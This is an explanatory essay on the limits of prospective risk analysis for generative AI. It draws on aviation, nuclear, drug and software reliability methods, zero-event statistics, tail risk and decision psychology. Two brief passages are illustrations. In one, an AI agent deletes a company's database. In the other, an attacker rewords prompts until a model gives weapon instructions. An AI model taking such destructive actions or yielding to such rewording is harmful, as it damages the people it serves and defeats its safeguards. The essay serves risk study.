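# Why prospective risk analysis is hard for fast-moving technologies such as generative AI

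## What prospective risk analysis is and what it needs

Prospective risk analysis means identifying the harms a technology could cause and estimating their likelihood and severity before they occur. Engineers do it for aircraft and nuclear reactors, and drug regulators do it for new medicines. Governments and companies now attempt it for generative AI, meaning systems that learn patterns from large amounts of data and produce text, images, code or actions. It is much harder for generative AI, and most of the reasons concern the information available to analysts rather than how dangerous the systems are.

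### The three questions

Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick's *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981) gives the usual definition of risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? An answer to the first question is a scenario, which describes a chain of events leading from a hazard to a harm. A hazard is a property or condition that can cause harm if something activates it, such as the radioactive fuel in a reactor. In one scenario, a cooling pump could fail, the backup pump could fail to start, and radiation could spread over a nearby town.

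The whole risk can be written as a list of rows, (s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), and so on, where s is a scenario, p is its probability and x is its consequences. The list can mislead if a number is wrong or a row is missing, and better estimates correct only the wrong numbers. An analyst can make the list formally complete by adding a last row for "everything else", but nobody knows what probability or consequences to enter there.

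A good scenario is very specific. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one that an American federal programme sent to insurers in 2024. A car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m., and a light south-westerly wind carries the caesium about ten kilometres. Although the attack is invented, an insurer can work out its losses because it knows which buildings and workers it covers there. Estimating the probability of the attack is a separate and much harder task.

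Some official definitions of risk leave out the scenario. The European Union's AI Act, for example, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. In *AI-Related Risk*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) find this too coarse and borrow a finer division from disaster research, into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. With a volcano, the eruption is the hazard, the people and buildings within reach are the exposure, and the lack of shelters or evacuation plans is the vulnerability. The paper's AI example is the recommender system that picks videos or advertisements. It does little harm to any one user, but nearly everyone online is exposed to it.

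Organisations work through these questions in a routine process. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sets out its stages, following the international standards. In planning, the organisation writes down what the system is for and how much risk it will accept. Identification then produces a list of hazards and scenarios, and analysis assigns likelihoods and consequences to them. Evaluation compares the results with the limits set in planning, and mitigation reduces any risks that exceed those limits. Prospective risk analysis covers identification and analysis. The later stages depend on it because an organisation can't compare a risk with a limit without some estimate of the risk's size.

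Analysts can also apply the same routine to past events. After an accident, investigators know that the chain of events is possible and can measure the damage. They still have to guess what would have happened without the project or policy under review, as Zanotti and colleagues point out. Before an accident, all three questions are open. In most industries, studying past events helps analysts assess future risks, because findings about one bridge or drug inform the analysis of the next, to the extent that the two are similar.

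### What aviation and nuclear power have to work with

Aviation has the best-known numerical limit. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, gives it in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for airliner makers. A failure that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill several people must have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. The limit applies to each such failure condition separately.

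British regulators arrived at the figure around the certification of Concorde, in a few steps of simple arithmetic. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They attributed roughly a tenth of these to the aircraft's own systems, which gave one per ten million hours. Then they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic system failures and divided the allowance equally among them:

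10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The starting figure serves as a base rate, which is how often an event has occurred among comparable cases. The reference class is the set of past cases that an analyst treats as comparable, here the flights of earlier airliners. The hundred failures were a working assumption that spared the regulators from adding up every hazard on the aircraft.

Nobody can check such a limit by flying, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to log a billion hours. Engineers therefore calculate the rate of the catastrophe from the rates of smaller failures. In one FAA example, one component fails twice in 100,000 hours and another fails once in a million. On a flight of two and a half hours, their chances of failure are 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. Multiplying these gives the chance that both fail on the same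 flight, 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in eight billion. Each of the smaller failures happens often enough in a large fleet that its rate can be estimated from ordinary service. The multiplication holds only if the failures are independent, so the FAA also calls for a search for common causes, such as a fire or a burst tyre that disables both parts at once.

This method needs known types of failure and a long operating record for the parts. It also needs a design that stays the same, or the record stops applying. When a manufacturer modifies an aircraft, it must at least work out whether the old safety assessment still holds.

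The inputs to the calculation are less precise than the limit suggests. The probabilities that the FAA accepts without further proof include two values for the chance that a flight runs into conditions requiring a stall warning. One is one in a hundred, from in-service observation, and the other is four in a million, from a study by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR. They differ by a factor of 2,500. The FAA also considers it infeasible to quantify crew errors. Partly for such reasons, it does not rely on the calculation alone and also requires, as a rule, that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

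Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets two thresholds for the yearly risk that an accident at a nuclear site kills a given person living outside it. Under its *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), that risk is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For accidents that kill a hundred people or more, the thresholds are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year. Most nuclear activities fall between the two thresholds, where inspectors concentrate on whether the operator has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk. The scheme goes back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 inquiry report recommended that the Health and Safety Executive publish guidelines on tolerable nuclear risk (HSE, 1992).

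These accident thresholds guide inspectors and do not legally bind operators. In *Fundamental Principles of safety assessment* (2023), ONR warns its inspectors that apparent compliance with the numbers does not on its own establish that a situation is acceptably safe. It also concedes that severe and rare accidents involve more uncertainty because there is little historical experience of them. So mature fields also calculate their worst cases without having seen them happen, but they have the advantage of building those calculations from parts they have observed.

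### A known harm with an unknown frequency

Carpenter and colleagues use the example of a new drug that might damage the liver, an easier case than a reactor accident, to show what most risk regulation takes for granted. Laboratory tests and scans detect liver damage, and doctors know what it does to a patient and roughly what it costs to treat. The open question is how often the drug causes liver damage at a given dose.

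A formula from insurance makes the point exact. The total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N,

where N is the number of harmful events up to that time and each Z is the loss from one of them. For the drug, the distribution of Z is largely known and N is missing. A trial can supply it. If the drug injures one patient in 1,000, a trial with 5,000 patients will produce about five cases, and more patients will sharpen the estimate. Even this convenience took a long time to build: medicine needed over a century to develop the shared vocabulary, the diagnostic tools and the reporting systems that let doctors count one case of liver damage as the same thing as another.

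### What generative AI lacks

Aviation engineers begin by listing the functions a system must perform, then ask what happens when each one fails. A language model has no such list. Zanotti and colleagues name uses in medicine, finance, programming and education, along with misuses such as writing malicious software or disinformation. Other companies can also train the model further for tasks its designers never had in mind. The standards call for identifying the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, but Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

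The system also changes. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (Klenk, 2025) describes the subject as a moving target, on which a well-supported claim can go out of date when the models or the ways of using them change. The failure rates used in an aviation calculation describe a part during the stable period after early defects and before it wears out. A model that its developer replaces within months may never have such a period. Its record describes a system that people are ceasing to use, and analysts have to establish each time how far that record applies to the successor.

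Other harms have not yet been observed. Zanotti and colleagues class many AI systems as experimental technologies, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's term for technologies whose risks and benefits are hard to estimate before people use them in practice. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, so many people were exposed to its risks while experience with it was still being gained. Zanotti and colleagues favour releasing a system to a few users first, as in a drug trial, but note that some effects may appear only when a large part of society uses the system.

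These gaps already affect how AI companies set limits. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers mostly use capability thresholds, levels of performance at which additional safeguards are required. These thresholds reflect whether a harm is possible but omit much of what determines how often it would happen, such as who would want to cause it. Developers also measure marginal risk, which is how much a new model changes the risk compared with a baseline. That baseline may be their own previous model or a competitor's, so it moves with the industry. If each of ten successive models is 10% riskier than the one before, each step looks small, but the last model is about 2.6 times as risky as the original baseline.

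Generative AI differs from the mature fields in degree, and the difference varies from harm to harm. A chatbot that gives a wrong diagnosis resembles the drug, because doctors know what a missed cancer leads to and only need to know how often it happens. Carpenter and colleagues' argument is hard to answer for total risk, because estimating it requires a complete list of what generative AI might do, and no one can claim to have one.

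### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and radical uncertainty

Economists use "risk" in a narrow sense for cases where the analyst can list the possible outcomes and justify a probability for each. Fire in an aircraft lavatory is a risk in this sense, and the FAA accepts a rate of 1.5 per ten million flight hours.

Under Knightian uncertainty, which the economist Frank Knight described in 1921, an analyst can list the possible outcomes but has no sound basis for assigning them probabilities. Sabotage at a nuclear plant is an example. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can identify the attractive targets and the harm an attack could do. It does not estimate the chance of an attack, because an intelligent adversary's deliberate plans do not lend themselves to numerical estimates as many safety problems do. It regulates security by qualitative judgement instead.

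Under radical uncertainty, a term that Carpenter and colleagues take from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King (2020), even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. For example, nobody can list in advance all the uses that people will find for a language model after its release. Carpenter and colleagues sort possible catastrophes into those already observed, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. They argue that deliberately writing scenarios moves events out of the unimagined group. That seems right, although finding new scenarios gives little indication of how many remain.

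The first difficulty with generative AI is its short track record. A few years without a catastrophe rule out only fairly high rates of catastrophe, yet people readily take them as a sign that none can happen. Analysts who list possible harms tend to start from problems they already know. As a result, nobody foresaw some of the harms from generative AI, and some harms that people feared have not occurred. The systems' capabilities grow in ways that are hard to extrapolate, and studies of their effects often describe last year's models, but companies and governments have to decide now. There is also a more basic dispute over whether anyone can justify a probability for a harm without precedent, and the answer affects which methods of analysis are worth using.

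## What can be inferred about an event that has never happened

When an event has never been recorded, a short calculation puts an upper limit on how often it happens. The record is much weaker evidence of how often the event probably happens, and almost no evidence of how bad it would be.

### The rule of three

Suppose that every use of a system has the same small probability p of causing a certain harm, and that the uses do not affect one another. The chance that n uses in a row pass without the harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians look for the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

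(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 uneventful uses, the 95% upper bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. A system that caused harm at that rate would do so about 3,000 times in its next million uses.

Medicine often uses the rule of three because short series without adverse events are common there. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presented it to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths, or even no complications. For fewer than about 30 trials, the rule overstates the bound. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), for small medical trials. Years can also be counted as trials. ChatGPT appeared in November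 2022, and four years without an AI catastrophe would leave open a yearly probability of up to 53%. Few people believe the risk is that high, but their reasons must come from something other than the absence of a catastrophe so far.

### From a bound to an estimate

The 0.3% is the highest rate still consistent with 1,000 event-free uses, but it is easy to mistake for a best estimate. In drug regulation, for example, guidance favours the rule of three for assigning a frequency to a side effect found only after approval, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the result can be higher than the true frequency.

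In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson instead propose estimating the risk as 2/(5n) after n uses without an event, or 0.04% after 1,000 uses. In one of their examples, a national audit found preventable deaths from sepsis in 1 in 100 cases. A hospital then changes its treatment and sees no preventable deaths in 50 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 6% for the risk, while their formula gives an estimate of 0.8%, which they interpret as a sign of improvement. The evidence for improvement is weak, however, because a hospital with an unchanged risk of 1% would see no such deaths in 50 patients about 60% of the time.

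Pierre-Simon Laplace had given an older answer in the eighteenth century, the rule of succession. He assumed that before the first trial every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of the event on the next trial is then the average of p, with each value weighted by how well it explains the clean record:

∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

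After 1,000 uses without the event, Laplace's estimate is 1 in 1,002. His starting assumption is a prior, a probability distribution describing what an analyst believes about p before seeing the record. The beta distributions are a convenient family of priors with two parameters, a and b. An analyst who uses one reasons as if they had already seen a events in a + b trials. After n more trials without an event, the estimate becomes a/(a + b + n). The table shows this estimate for four priors, including the Jeffreys prior, another common choice for analysts who want to assume as little as possible.

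| Prior | Estimate before the record | Estimate after 1,000 clean uses | Expected events in the next million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace (a = 1, b = 1) | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,002 | about 1,000 |
| Jeffreys (a = 0.5, b = 0.5) | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,002 | about 500 |
| Pessimist (a = 10, b = 990) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 5,000 |
| Optimist (a = 1, b = 999,999) | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,001,000 | about 1 |

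All four analysts have seen the same 1,000 uses. The estimates of the two who claim to know nothing differ by a factor of two, while those of the pessimist and the optimist differ by a factor of 5,000. The clean record has halved the pessimist's estimate and barely changed the optimist's. Either estimate could be reasonable if the earlier trials it assumes were real, for instance as the record of a very similar system. An analyst who starts from a probability of exactly zero will keep that estimate whatever happens.

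Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object to priors meant to express ignorance, because these put half their weight on rates above 50%, which nobody believes about a serious side effect. Their example is a new X-ray contrast agent that has caused no serious reaction in 167 patients, while the old one caused 15 in 10,000. By the rule of three, the new agent's rate could be as high as 1.8%. They instead choose a prior with the old agent's rate as its average and a 95% chance that the new rate is below five times that. The results from the 167 patients then lower the estimate from 0.15% to 0.022%. This is a large drop for such a small sample, since even the old agent would have caused no serious reaction in 167 patients 78% of the time. The estimate drops so far because the prior puts a great deal of weight near zero and a little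 on much higher rates, which the 167 results mostly rule out.

A high estimate is not always the cautious one either. Overestimating a medical test's false-positive rate, for example, makes a patient who tests positive seem less likely to be ill. Smith's newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The doctors needed the test's false-positive rate to work out whether she was ill. Using the rule-of-three bound for that rate puts her chance of having the disorder below 2%, while a rate of zero would make her illness certain. Smith and his co-authors consulted medical experts about a prior and estimated a false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000, which put her chance at about 5%.

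### How long a test would have to run

By the same rule, an analyst who wants 95% confidence that a rate is below p needs about 3/p trials without an event. Showing that a rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials, which is often feasible. Safety-critical industries require much lower rates, which would take an impractical number of trials to demonstrate.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, worked this out for computers that control aircraft, trains and industrial plants. If software has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the analyst brings no prior knowledge, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is

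t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

If testing is the only evidence, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000, so an analyst who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion. Prior knowledge can shorten the test, but the conclusion then rests almost entirely on that knowledge. In one example, the requirement is an even chance of running a million hours without failure, and the budget allows a test of 1,000. The engineers can conclude that the program meets the requirement only if they essentially believed it did before testing began.

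Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour mission, they calculated that testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see a single failure. The wait would fall to 114,000 years with ten copies and 114 years with 10,000, but they note that budgets rarely allow more than ten.

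Repairing faults as they appear improves reliability more and more slowly. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a military-style command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold, from about 289 to 1,054, as engineers removed faults, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Testing tends to reveal the faults that cause frequent failures first, leaving many that rarely cause one. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

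Self-driving cars have a less extreme target, which is to kill no more people per mile than human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far the cars would have to drive to show this. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

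Generative AI's one advantage here is its volume of use. A chatbot with 100 million uses a day completes three million in about 45 minutes, so a developer can soon show that an easily noticed error occurs in fewer than one use in a million. Most of that evidence arrives only after release, though. Volume also doesn't help with a catastrophe that has to be rare across the whole service. Showing with 95% confidence that such an event happens less than once a century would require running the service for three centuries at the same volume without one.

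### Where the assumptions fail

These calculations treat the trials as repeated draws from one unchanging process, but with generative AI the process changes when a developer replaces the model. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem for ordinary software, where even a repair can introduce a new fault. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired software for a long time. They also distinguish two errors in arguing from similar products. The sample of old products may be too small, or the new product may not belong with them because it has an important feature that none of them had. There is no accepted measure of similarity between two programs that would settle whether it belongs.

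An analyst can treat each model, rather than each use of a model, as a single trial. If five models in a row have caused no catastrophe, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 7 chance that the sixth will cause one. This figure is crude, but pooling all the uses of the five models is justified only if the sixth behaves like them.

Growth in use makes an event more likely even when the model stays the same. By the rule of three, a year without an event is consistent with up to three expected events in the next year at the same volume of use, and up to 30 if use grows tenfold. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, that growth raises the chance of at least one event in the next year from 50% to 91%. The kind of use changes as well. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and nobody knows how to convert a result from one setting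 to the next. Ziosi and colleagues observe that a language model's capabilities depend on the prompts, the tools that a developer connects and the other systems around the model. A clean record as a chat assistant is therefore weak evidence about the same model once it can send emails and run programs.

Adversaries also make a system's failure rate hard to infer from tests. Software does not wear out, and Butler and Finelli attribute the randomness of its failures to the inputs it receives. A language model adds some randomness when it picks words, but its failure rate still depends heavily on who is using it. Suppose that one prompt in ten million makes a model give usable instructions for a weapon. A test with a million randomly chosen prompts would find no such prompt about 90% of the time. An attacker, however, rewords his request until something works, then uses that wording every time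 and perhaps publishes it. From then on, the frequency of the harm depends on how many people want to cause it, which the earlier tests did not measure.

Failures can also happen together. Butler and Finelli consider three separately written programs that control a machine by majority vote, each running once a second and giving a wrong answer once in a million runs. If the programs fail independently, the voting system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, its chance of failing in a given hour could be anything from zero to about 1%. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would allow. A plausible explanation, given by Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every programmer.

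Copies of a language model have much more in common than those 27 programs, since they are the same program. A million conversations without incident may therefore count as only one trial of a fault that an outside event would trigger in every copy at once, even if they count as a million trials of an ordinary mistake. American telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large network outage on 15 January 1990.

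Finally, a lack of reports can also mean that nobody noticed or reported the events. A chatbot's developer, for example, may never learn that it gave a user a wrong diagnosis. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that reviewers of clinical trials check how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long. If only one event in ten is reported, 1,000 uses without a report provide about as much evidence as 100 uses in which every event would be reported, and the upper bound on the event rate rises from 0.3% to 3%.

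### The worst event so far

The loss formula includes the size of each loss as well as its frequency. People often misjudge size by assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. Carpenter and colleagues call this mistake the Lucretius problem, a term Nassim Taleb named after the Roman poet.

If n past losses and one future loss are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each of the n + 1 losses is equally likely to be the largest, so the next one sets a record with probability 1/(n + 1). After nine events that is 10%, and after 99 it is 1%. Over the next m events, the chance of at least one new record is m/(n + m). A planner who prepares for the worst flood in 50 years of yearly measurements therefore has an even chance of seeing a worse one within the next 50. For a harm that has never occurred, n is zero, so the first event is certain to set the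 record.

How far a new record loss exceeds the old one depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly the probability falls as losses grow. The exponential distribution, which Carpenter and colleagues mention as one of the simplest choices for the size of a loss, has a thin tail. If losses follow this distribution and average $1 million, the next record will on average exceed the old one by $1 million, however high the old one was. After 100 such losses, the record is typically about $5 million, and the chance that a new record at least doubles it is below 1%.

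Under a heavy-tailed distribution, very large losses are rare but not negligible. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, where the chance of a loss above x falls in proportion to x^(−α). With α = 1.5, a new record is on average three times the old one. It has a 35% chance of being at least double the old record and a 3% chance of being at least ten times as large. If α is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite, and the average of past losses does not converge to a finite value, however many losses an analyst collects.

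An analyst needs a fair number of large losses to tell these cases apart, and there are none from generative AI catastrophes. Losses do have a ceiling, because an accident can't kill more people or destroy more property than the system can reach, but that ceiling may be far above any loss on record. Carpenter and colleagues add that the distribution may shift over time, so that the worst losses get worse or very bad ones become more common. Either change would make the chance of a new record higher than 1/(n + 1), though better safeguards could make it lower.

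### The anthropic shadow

The record may also be misleading for the very worst events, because no one would be alive to observe a past human extinction. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this makes survivors underestimate the rate of disasters that could cause extinction, including asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions.

Their basic model has a catastrophe that occurs with probability P and, when it occurs, kills everyone with probability Q. Among the worlds that still contain observers, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

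P(1 − Q) ÷ (1 − PQ).

If P is 50% and Q is 90%, the share is about 9%. Survivors who took this share for the true probability would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. As Q approaches 1, the share approaches zero for any P below 1, so even a very frequent catastrophe would leave almost no trace in the survivors' past.

Critics of the argument hold that survival is itself evidence. Suppose that catastrophes occurred in k of n periods and people survived them all. The probability of this history, including their survival, is proportional to P^k(1 − P)^(n−k) as P varies. This is the formula an analyst would use for any ordinary count, and it does not contain Q. Survivors see too few catastrophes, but their survival would also have been unlikely if catastrophes were frequent. These two effects cancel exactly, so the rule of three applies to extinction as it does to surgery.

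The shadow appears only if the analyst treats survival as given before looking at the record, reasoning that nobody could have observed anything else. For a catastrophe that always kills everyone, a clean record is then certain whatever P is, so it carries no information about P. John Leslie's story of the firing squad counts against this approach. A prisoner whose fifty executioners all miss could not have observed his own death, yet he has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Defenders of the shadow can reply that in a universe with many inhabited planets, somebody survives at almost any rate of catastrophe, and only survivors ask how high the rate is. Philosophers have not settled how to reason about one's own existence in such cases, so it is still unclear how large the shadow is, or whether it exists.

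The anthropic shadow, the bias that arises because people can only observe a history they survived, does not affect all evidence. Astronomers can count craters on the Moon, which record impacts that could not have killed anyone on Earth, but new technologies have no comparable outside record. The shadow also applies only to events that would leave few or no observers. A cyberattack or an engineered pandemic that killed a million people would leave plenty of witnesses, so the absence of such an event from the record is ordinary evidence. For extinction through AI, it has so far made little practical difference whether survival counts as evidence. Even if it counts in full, four years without extinction exclude only yearly probabilities above 53%, at 95% confidence.

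## Why people treat what has not happened as impossible

A short record without harm rules out only high rates of harm, as the rule of three shows, yet people often infer that what has never happened will not happen. Psychologists have found several causes of this inference, some in how people imagine events and others in how they learn from repeated experience and near misses.

### What comes easily to mind

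People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, named this shortcut the availability heuristic and showed how it leads to errors. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, and K is about twice as common. But 105 people chose the first letter for most of the consonants, presumably because words that start with K are easier to think of than words with K as the third letter.

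In another study, people listened to a list of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Afterwards, 80 of 99 listeners wrongly judged that the list had more names of the sex with the famous people. A separate group tried to write down the names from memory and recalled an average of 12.3 famous names and 8.4 of the others.

People cannot recall examples of an event that has never happened. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people instead try to construct a scenario leading to it, and consider the event impossible or very unlikely if no reasonable scenario comes to mind. They also expected people to imagine simple scenarios in which most things stay as they are, and to assume that an opponent will show less initiative than they would themselves. Someone designing safeguards for a chatbot might, for example, picture an attacker who tries one trick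 and gives up. These ideas were speculative. The ten studies in their paper all asked about things that can be counted, such as letters and names, and none tested a judgement about an unprecedented event.

Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports this. The geographer Robert Kates, whom Tversky and Kahneman quote, studied flood plain management in 1962 and found that recent floods appeared to set an upper limit on the losses that managers thought they should worry about. This is the Lucretius problem in practice, although Kates observed people who lived with floods and did not run an experiment.

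People can also picture an event clearly and still dismiss it. American agencies had warnings before 11 September 2001 that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, but the FBI and the FAA judged such a plot highly unlikely and did not act. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, use the case to illustrate how people simplify decisions by rounding small probabilities down to zero.

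Not everyone treats a small risk as zero. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (1993), McClelland, Schulze and Coursey let people bid for insurance against a 1% chance of losing money. Some bid nothing, while others bid far more than the average loss. Reporting only the average bid would have hidden both mistakes.

### Learning from a few trials

Parents who look up the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough may read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after it. Their doctor knows the same figure, but a doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93% chance of never having seen such a seizure. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues use this example in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* to ask whether people treat a rare event differently when they learn about it from experience.

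In their experiment, published in 2004, 100 students chose between gambles. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each press showed one outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble. They could press as often as they liked at no cost before making one choice for real money. Each student faced three of the six problems below, so each percentage comes from 25 people.

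| First option | Second option | Chose the first after reading | Chose the first after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 for certain | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
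| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

Of these problems, the 10% chance of losing 32 most resembles a technology that usually works and occasionally does great damage. Its average loss is 3.2, slightly more than the certain loss of 3, but twice as many students chose it after sampling as after reading. In all six problems, the samplers chose as if the rare outcome mattered less than its probability warranted. The 20-point difference in the second problem was small enough to be due to chance.

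The main cause was that the students sampled very little. They typically made about 15 draws, or roughly seven from each option, and someone who draws seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing a 10% outcome. Even with larger samples, more people see too few rare events than too many. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times, they will see a 10% outcome twice on average, but about 392 will see it once or never, 285 will see it exactly twice, and 323 will see it more often.

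The outcomes the students saw affected their choices. In the problem with the large loss, all 12 students who had seen that loss less often than its probability implied took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13.

Recent draws also counted for more than early ones. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. A rare event is unlikely to be among the last few things that happened, so this habit could lead people to neglect it even after long observation.

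Later research confirmed the gap between the two ways of learning but found it to be smaller. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig's *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The average gap was 10 or 13 percentage points, depending on the measure, compared with 36 in the original experiment. It was about 20 points when one option was certain, and on one of the measures it nearly vanished when both were risky. When people could choose how much to sample, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of cases. Ten of 21 studies found that recent outcomes carried more weight, nine found no such effect, and two found that early outcomes did.

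Researchers disagree about whether small samples fully explain why people underweight rare events. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that people who sample simply see too few rare events. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, contend that small samples are not the only cause. If they were, showing people the full record would correct the mistake. Wulff and colleagues picked out 3,681 choices in which the frequencies people had seen were close to the true probabilities, and these choices still differed from those of people who were told the probabilities. More complete data would therefore probably help, but it might not be enough.

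### Near misses that count as successes

In the sampling experiments, an outcome either occurred or did not. Real systems also produce near misses, in which a failure begins and only chance prevents the harm. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that organisations fail to learn from near misses because they judge them as successes and so feel safer.

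In one experiment by Dillon and Tinsley, people had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely storm that had a 40% chance of wrecking its wheels. Everyone received the failure data, but only one group also learned of earlier near misses, in which the rover had driven through storms undamaged. About three quarters of that group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others, according to *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), a later account by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen.

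Both groups already knew the risk, so surviving a storm was not the good evidence of safety it would be if nobody knew how dangerous storms are. When asked, both still put the risk at 40%. The near misses made people more comfortable with that risk without changing their estimate of it. Dillon and Tinsley therefore distinguish the risk that people calculate from the risk that they feel. An analyst may supply a correct probability and still have no effect on the decision.

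The same account describes a test in which people, including NASA staff, rated a fictional project manager who had skipped safety checks on a spacecraft. In one version, a design flaw caused a problem after launch, but the mission survived because the sun happened to be in the right position. People rated the manager about as highly in this version as in one where nothing went wrong. They were much more critical when the same flaw ended the mission, although his decisions were identical.

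Near misses can also make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people take more risks after a near miss if they see it as a disaster that did not occur, but can become more cautious if they see it as a disaster that almost did. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace safety professionals, reports that most people find near misses reassuring. Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's database and someone happens to have copied it the day before. The company could record this as a successful recovery or as a loss that only luck prevented.

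### The Challenger accident

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew members. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. The shuttle programme's 24 earlier flights had all returned safely.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the lowest from management. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

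The flight record was weak evidence for management's view. If the true risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the shuttle would still have had a 79% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

Feynman also described how NASA treated damage as evidence of safety. On one flight, gas had eroded an O-ring by a third of its radius. Tests had shown that a ring failed only when the damage was a full radius deep, so NASA claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode. Any erosion meant the engineers did not understand something that was happening, and they had no reason to expect it to stop at a third the next time. He compared the argument to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

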